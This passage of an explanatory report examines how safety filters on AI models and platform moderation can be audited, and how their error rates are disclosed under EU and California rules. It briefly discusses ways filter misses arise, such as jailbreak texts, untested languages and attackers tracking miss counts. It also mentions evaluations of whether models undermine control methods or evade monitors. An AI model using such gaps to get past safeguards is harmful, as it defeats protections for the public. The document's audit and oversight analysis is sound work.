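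The row for everything else is a bigger problem because it is based on 60 questions in four subjects. The filter blocked none of them, so the true block rate could be as high as 5%. A 5% rate would raise the general chatbot's false positive rate from 3% to about 8%, and the coding service's from 0.1% to about 5%. To lower that upper limit to 0.1%, a tester would need to ask about 3,000 varied questions and have none blocked. The company can calculate a similar limit from its trigger rate without asking any questions.

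Weighting by subject also doesn't change the style of the questions. People upload a lab report or paste half an essay into a chatbot, but they rarely type multiple-choice questions. The filter may treat a lab report or an essay differently from an exam question on the same subject.

### Repeating a probe

The tester warned that the results were a snapshot, because Anthropic could change the filter at any time without changing the model. Anyone who had run the same 120 questions before and after Anthropic's August update could have checked, at least for exam questions, the company's claim that biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

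A probe that tracks a filter over time needs more than the original script:

- Some questions should stay the same in every round, so that any change in the results comes from the filter. Others should be new each time. If the filter stops blocking the old questions but still blocks new ones on the same subjects, engineers may have trained it on the published test.
- A control model should get every question in every round, to catch faults in the script or the connection.
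- Several accounts should send the same questions in random order. A company may treat accounts differently because of their country, their verification status or their earlier flags, and an account that sends hundreds of virology questions in an hour looks unusual.
- Each record should contain the time, product, software version and complete response, including any notice that a different model answered. Fable users can turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation.
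- Each question should go out more than once, since the model's answers vary and the filter checks them too.

Testers should compare the rounds question by question. Suppose the filter blocks 43 of the 120 questions in one month and 36 in the next. If it stopped blocking 12 questions and started blocking 5 others, the evidence for a real improvement is weak, because a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 14% of the time. The evidence is stronger if it stopped blocking 7 and started blocking none, because chance would produce such a split less than 2% of the time.

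Five accounts sending the same 120 questions produce 600 results, but the margins of error should allow for results being grouped by question and by account. If one account gets twice as many blocks as the others, the tester has learned that the account affects how often the filter blocks, but can't tell how many users face the higher rate.

### Testing for missed harm

Outsiders can test for over-blocking fairly safely, because they only need harmless questions. To find misses, they have to send requests that the filter ought to block and then judge whether the answers are dangerous.

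The company may ban an outsider's account for testing its filter, and in some countries the test could break laws on computer misuse or dangerous materials. A test that gets past the filter also leaves the tester with a dangerous answer to keep secure, and publishing how it worked could help attackers.

Legal protection for such work is usually called a safe harbour. The company promises in writing not to ban or sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as staying within certain subjects, storing answers securely and reporting weaknesses privately before publishing them. A company can't promise that prosecutors or third parties won't act, so researchers may also want protection written into law.

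Coordinating with the company can affect the results, because if it knows which accounts belong to testers, it can watch them more closely than it would watch an attacker. A neutral third party could hold the list of accounts instead. If the company's investigators became suspicious of a tester's account, the third party could confirm that the tester was authorised.

Even a lawful, well-run test can't measure the false negative rate for real traffic. It measures the share of the tester's own requests that got through. Weighting test results to match real traffic can correct the rate of wrong blocks, since a company can count how many harmless questions concern chemistry, for example. This correction doesn't work for missed attacks because even the company hasn't seen them, so it doesn't know how often attackers use each technique.

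Outsiders could safely check whether a filter is running at all. Antivirus companies have long used a harmless test file that their products deliberately treat as a virus. An AI company could publish a harmless phrase that its filter always flags, and customers could send it through every product and cloud platform that offers the model. If the phrase went unflagged anywhere, that would reveal a gap in coverage like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The test wouldn't show whether the filter recognises real attacks.

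### Donated conversations

Some users let researchers publish their conversations, which gives outsiders real requests to work with. WildChat, which Anthropic's researchers used to set filter thresholds, contains chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish them. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from 2023, mostly from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI models.

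Outsiders can use such collections to improve a probe. For example, they can test a current filter on ordinary language and a wide range of subjects by sending it several thousand plainly harmless requests from WildChat. If they have direct access to a filter, such as one that anyone can download, they can also run it on the whole collection and then label samples of what it flagged and what it passed. This is a full sampling audit that includes misses, but it covers only the donated traffic.

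Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, similarly searched 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but for hostility and pressure from users towards the model, not for dangerous requests. As detectors, they used a list of word patterns and the labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier that came with the data. Of the users' messages, 4.96% were flagged by at least one of the two.

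The researchers also read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, and found 4 that should have been flagged. If those 29 were typical of unflagged messages, about 13 in every 100 messages overall should have been flagged but weren't, while the detectors caught at most 5 in 100. The estimate is very rough because the sample is so small, but even at the low end of its interval, the detectors would have missed about half of the messages they should have flagged.

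The study also shows that a trigger rate depends strongly on a service's users. The same moderation classifier labelled messages to every model, yet the share of conversations it flagged for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. Much of this difference was already present in users' first messages, before the model had answered. Zeng and colleagues conclude that some models attract more hostile users. Someone comparing two companies' trigger rates could easily mistake a difference in users for a difference in filters.

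They also warn against treating their rates as typical of AI use in general, because people go to Chatbot Arena to test models. More than a third of the flagged messages were exact copies of earlier flagged ones, and many of the copies were well-known jailbreak texts. Donated logs may therefore contain too many playful attackers and too few serious ones, who have good reason not to publish their conversations. The logs also leave out people with confidential work, including most businesses, and patients with embarrassing questions. The 2023 conversations contain little of the long automated work with files and tools that people now give to AI models.

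Researchers could reduce some of these gaps by paying a representative panel of users to donate their chat histories. If 2,000 people each contributed 300 exchanges, and the invented service's error rates applied to them, the 600,000 exchanges would contain about 480 wrong flags and 30 misses. That would be enough wrong flags for a useful estimate, provided the histories recorded the filter's blocks. In practice, the number of misses would probably be close to zero, because hardly any attackers would join.

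### Evaluators inside the companies

A few outsiders have recently gained much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

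METR could in principle audit the filter, but its access doesn't guarantee that it can. Anthropic's employees can't read stored Fable conversations by default, so someone with the same rights couldn't automatically draw a sample of them. Anthropic also compares METR's researchers to colleagues who work on alignment, which concerns whether a model does what its developers intend, not whether a filter stops customers from misusing the model.

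Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic's models, has a more relevant assignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists "testing model safeguards" among the firm's tasks. This could mean attacking the filter to find weaknesses, which would not produce an error rate for real traffic. Anthropic and Accenture should be able to afford a proper audit, since each expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. At an assumed $5 per expert label, 10,000 labels a day would cost about $18 million a year.

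OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Filters on customer traffic are mostly outside its initial scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying that the first assessments concern models "during training and internal use". The planned work includes:

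- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors again.
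- According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal tests for problems such as deception.

METR's search for failures that monitors missed comes closest of these to measuring a false negative rate. The same methods could work for a filter on customer traffic if OpenAI gave METR a random sample of that traffic.

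Critics say OpenAI has offered much less than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the evaluators have narrow assignments, that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Access to employees matters for a filter audit because they know which products the filter doesn't cover and which exchanges never reach the logs.

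### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few agreed categories, including customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Redacting customer data would remove examples of wrongly blocked requests from a report, but there would be little reason to redact an error rate.

OpenAI's terms make publication less certain. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, which would presumably include an unpublished false negative rate. Transluce could then say that the restriction had affected its conclusions, and OpenAI's board-level safety committee would still see the full report. Apollo Research has a stronger safeguard, since OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms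 it or Apollo can establish it independently.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Delay is reasonable when the finding is a technique that defeats a filter, since attackers could copy it. The argument is much weaker for a false positive rate, because attackers learn almost nothing from it. Delay also makes the published rate more likely to describe an outdated filter.

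### Researcher access under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to obtain data without an invitation from the company. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers apply to a national regulator for access to non-public data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. If the regulator approves the application, it asks the platform to supply the data.

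| | Embedded evaluators | Article 40 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | The AI company | A national regulator, from those who apply |
| Who sets the topic | Mostly the company, by agreement with the evaluator | The researcher, within the study of systemic risks in the EU |
| What they can see | Internal tools, tests and models, depending on the agreement | The particular data that the regulator requests |
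| Publication | Subject to agreed redactions, and sometimes delays | Results must be free to the public, with personal and confidential data protected |

A researcher studying a social platform could use Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act to request a random sample of posts that its filter passed and posts that it removed. The Act applies to an AI company only if the European Commission has designated one of its services, and the research must concern systemic risks in the EU. A study of wrongly blocked health questions could qualify if the researcher showed that the blocking posed a risk to public health or freedom of information.

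A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken the security of its service, but it has to propose another way to provide suitable data. An AI company would probably object to handing over exchanges in which an attacker got past its filter. It could instead let the researcher choose a random sample, label it on the company's secure computers, and take away only the counts.

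## Which error rates do companies publish, and can they be compared?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires companies to publish some error figures even if no researcher requests them. The largest social platforms now report the accuracy of their automated moderation every six months in a common format. But each platform chooses its own test data, so the figures can't be used to rank the platforms. The main AI laws in the EU and California don't require companies to publish similar figures for safety filters.

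### The duty in Article 15

Article 15 of the DSA requires online services that carry or store users' content, except those run by small companies, to report on their moderation at least once a year. A service that uses automated tools must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and "possible rate of error". Very large platforms must report twice a year and break the indicators down by official EU language.

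The Digital Services Act didn't define accuracy. It also didn't specify which data a platform should use to measure it, or whose judgement counts as the truth. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, pointed out that the literal meaning of accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, doesn't suit a problem where violations are rare.

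A reporting template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires three figures for content that automated systems remove: accuracy, precision (1 minus the false discovery rate) and recall (1 minus the false negative rate).

Platforms must explain how they calculated these figures, but they can choose their own sampling method and labellers. The false positive rate appears only in a list of optional examples.

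Very large platforms first used the template for July to December 2025 and published the results in February 2026. For most other services, the first full year under the template is 2026. The European Commission's announcement of the first reports, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), gives the volume of moderation decisions, not their accuracy, as its example of an easy comparison.

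### What the first common reports contain

Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures for the eight largest social platforms, five of which are shown below. The last column, calculated from the other three, estimates the share of items in each platform's test data that broke the rules.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most about 1% |
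| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

The calculation works because every wrong decision is either a miss or a wrong removal. With A for accuracy, P for precision, R for recall and π for the share of violating items in the test data,

1 − A = π × [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P]

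The first term in the brackets counts the misses, and the second counts the wrong removals. Solving for π gives the last column, provided a platform measured all three figures on the same data.

YouTube's automated removals caught about one violating item in 670. Their accuracy was still 98.9%, the same as a system that removed nothing would have scored on the same data. Recall could be this low even if YouTube's software found most violations, because it may mostly flag videos for people to review, and YouTube may have counted only the removals the software made alone.

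TikTok's figures look much better, but the test data probably came from videos that TikTok's systems or users had already flagged as suspicious, since a random sample of uploads would not be 96% violating. In that case, the 93.8% leaves out violating videos that nobody suspected. The figures also imply that the system wrongly removed at least 40% of the few harmless items in the data. That rate is a poor guide to how the system handles ordinary harmless videos, which are much easier to judge.

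Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but these figures can't all describe the same data. With precision P and recall R, accuracy can't fall below 1 / (1/P + 1/R − 1), which is about 90% here. Snapchat may have averaged results from several classifiers or used a different sample for each figure.

The companies' precision figures, highest for X and lowest for YouTube, largely reflect differences in their test sets. The breakdowns by language don't help much either, because Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

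Readers also can't reliably convert the percentages into numbers of wrong removals. YouTube's report lists about 30 million actions on user content that it took on its own initiative under its terms of service. Trujillo and colleagues found only about 170,000 such actions in the EU's public database, though the two counts should match. If 13.65% of these actions were wrong, the rate implied by YouTube's precision figure for automated removals, there would be about 4.1 million mistakes by YouTube's count and about 23,000 by the database's.

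Comparing one platform with itself over time can be just as misleading. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, without defining it. For the second half, TikTok reported 91.8% under the new template. TikTok probably changed what it measured, which would explain the apparent tenfold rise in its error rate. A rate that counts only successful appeals as errors could easily reach 99%. The number of removals also rose, from 27.8 million to about 112 million, and Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the new total included comments for the first time.

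### Meta's estimates of its own mistakes

Meta's figures on wrong removals show how a company's claims can change from one report to the next. In January 2025, when it announced looser rules on speech, Meta estimated that one or two out of every ten removals may have been mistakes. It did not explain how it had arrived at this range. Its later claims use different measures:

| Period | Claim | Area |
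|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10–20% of removals may be wrong | Worldwide |
| First quarter of 2025 | Mistakes cut in half | United States |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Mistakes cut by more than 75% | United States |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | Worldwide |
| End of June 2026 | Precision around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | Worldwide |

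The second of the two American claims comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Both claims concern mistakes, which a company can reduce simply by removing less. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, of which 150,000 are harmless. It then halves its removals, and the share that are wrong falls from 15% to 7.5%. Mistakes fall by 75%, to 37,500, but correct removals also fall, from 850,000 to 462,500. Unless people are posting less harmful material, hundreds of thousands more violating posts stay up.

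The precision figures are better evidence because Meta has described its method. Reviewers label samples of the content Meta acted on, and the company calculates a 95% interval. Two people may review the same item, with a third to break ties. The measurement covers most enforcement actions. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume*, the company then combines precision with the number of actions to estimate how many were wrong.

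By this measure, about 9% of Facebook's removals were wrong in mid-2026. That is a clear improvement if the true share in December 2024 was 20%, but only a slight one if it was 10%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also divides the same mistakes by everything people posted, which gives less than 0.1%. That can still mean many mistakes, because people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

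Facebook's DSA report gives a third figure for roughly the same period. It reports 96% precision, which implies that 4% of removals were wrong, less than half the worldwide share. Both error rates can be right, and a journalist could accurately quote either as Facebook's, because the DSA figure covers automated removals in the EU and the worldwide figure covers most removals, including those by human reviewers.

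Averages can also hide short failures. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled its false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. If false positives doubled for three days, the quarter's total would rise by only about 3%.

It is unclear whether the looser approach let more harmful content through. The trade publication Social Media Today argued that Meta's summary was misleading, because the company was making fewer mistakes while taking less action on terrorism and hateful content. Prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, stayed about the same in most areas. In the third quarter of 2025 it rose on both platforms for nudity and violent content, and on Facebook for bullying. Meta attributed these increases largely to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. Later figures are also inconclusive, since the measured prevalence of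 violent content on Facebook fell at the end of 2025 but had risen again by mid-2026.

The labelling change could also affect precision. If the same reviewers label the removed content, and training makes them recognise more violations, they will count more removals as correct. Measured precision and prevalence would then both rise, even if the platform and its users had not changed.

### Scanning private messages for child abuse material

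The EU tried a narrower reporting duty before the DSA. A temporary regulation in 2021 allowed email and messaging services to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material, which EU privacy rules would otherwise have prevented. Companies that did so had to publish the numbers and ratios of false positives for each technology they used, but not an estimate of how much material they missed.

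The breakdown by technology matters because matching images against a database of known material rarely goes wrong, while detecting new images, or adults grooming children, is much harder. Suppose a company finds 100,000 matches with known images, of which 0.1% are wrong, and its software flags 1,000 new images, of which 20% are wrong. The combined false discovery rate is only 0.3%, although two thirds of the mistakes come from the new images.

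Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that filed reports. When the Commission reviewed the regulation in December 2023, it found the data too incomplete and inconsistent to determine definitively whether the scanning was proportionate. The companies had no common reporting form until the Commission introduced one in late 2024. The regulation was nearing its end by then, because an extension earlier that year had set it to expire on April 3, 2026. A common form could make companies fill in the same fields, but the DSA reports show that they could still enter different measurements.

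### What AI companies disclose

AI companies publish test results, trigger rates and descriptions of their filters more often than measured error rates. The Anthropic safeguards report of May 2025, for example, gives these results for a biology filter shortly before launch:

| Test | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions on hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT, a test of practical virology | 72.3% |
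| Material from an internal trial in planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful questions, disguised in about 10,000 ways with known techniques | 99.7% |

None of these gives a false negative rate for real use. The first row, where the filter missed a third of the questions, could make it look worse than it is, because both public tests leave out the most dangerous questions and Anthropic didn't expect to block all the rest. All 10,000 items in the last row came from 25 questions and used techniques that Anthropic already knew, so that result could make the filter look better than it is.

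The report also shows how much false positive rates depend on the test. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained a filter on variations of earlier attacks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic's filters have flagged far less than 1% of ordinary traffic, so using 21.5% as the rate for typical users would overstate it by a factor of hundreds.

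One forecast in the report does concern conditions after launch. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known techniques for defeating the filter across a whole field to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The company could later check this against its own records, but it would learn how often attackers had an opportunity, not how many harmful requests succeeded.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the protections on the company's models and gives most of its conclusions in words rather than numbers. It rates the risk that the models help people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Such ratings draw on many kinds of evidence, including judgements about who might attempt an attack, so an error rate could not replace them. But outsiders can't check a verbal rating against data, and Anthropic had to raise this one after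 discovering that its biology filters had been off on its contractors' platforms.

### What AI laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report incidents and to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code asks them to monitor their models after release, for example through user feedback, bug bounties or privacy-protecting analysis of logs. It also asks them to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards.

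California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents.

None of the Act, the code or SB 53 requires a company to publish how often a deployed filter makes mistakes. Incident reports can't supply that rate, because they don't show how many harmful requests got through the filter. Two incidents in a year could result from three such requests or from three thousand.

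The DSA doesn't clearly fill the gap either, although OpenAI already files reports under it. It defines moderation as action against material that users provide, which fits a social media post much better than an AI model's answer.

### What a usable figure needs

A lawmaker who wanted comparable error rates for AI filters would have to specify more than the DSA template does. Here is what a company running the invented service could publish from the audits described earlier:

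| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy and filter version | Cybersecurity policy of September 1, filter version 3.2 |
| Unit | One exchange |
| Population | All 10 million exchanges that the filter checked on September 10 |
| Sampling method | 400 random flagged exchanges, and 10,000 unflagged ones from two score groups |
| Labeller | Two security specialists who can read the whole session, with a third for ties |
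| Wrong flags | 80% of flags (95% interval 76–84%), or about 8,000 |
| Misses | About 500 (300–700), plus up to 5,900 that the audit can't rule out |
| Coverage | The filter checked 99.8% of the exchanges that the model answered |

With this information, another company could repeat the measurement on its own traffic, and readers could see where the two methods differed. The results still wouldn't form a fair ranking, because some services get harder requests than others. A shared set of test requests, labelled by the same people and run through both filters, would help separate the quality of the filters from the difficulty of the traffic.

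The row on misses shows why a company might not want to be the first to publish its miss rate. An honest company would have to report that its filter probably catches 80% of harmful exchanges but might catch as few as 24%. A competitor that published only a 99.7% block rate on known attacks would look far safer. A legal duty to publish would remove some of this disadvantage if it applied to every company and required the same calculation.

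### What to keep from attackers

Companies also have a security reason for withholding details. Anthropic redacted its 2025 safeguards report partly to remove "information that could enable threat actors". An attacker could use the filter's thresholds, the prompts in its test set or a list of the techniques it misses. If a company published its number of misses every day, a group trying a new technique at scale might also see the number rise and learn that the technique was working.

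An attacker learns much less from a quarterly total. Someone who reads that a filter misses 20% of harmful exchanges still doesn't know which wording gets through, and can learn more by sending the model a few requests and seeing which ones it answers.

The security argument against publishing error rates is strongest for detailed breakdowns. If a company disclosed that its filter misses 10% of harmful requests in English but 60% in another language, attackers would know to switch languages. But regulators have good reason to want the figure, and so do users who speak that language. The company could publish its rate of wrong blocks for each language, since those rates help attackers very little. It could share the breakdown of misses only with a regulator or an outside evaluator until it has fixed the weakness.
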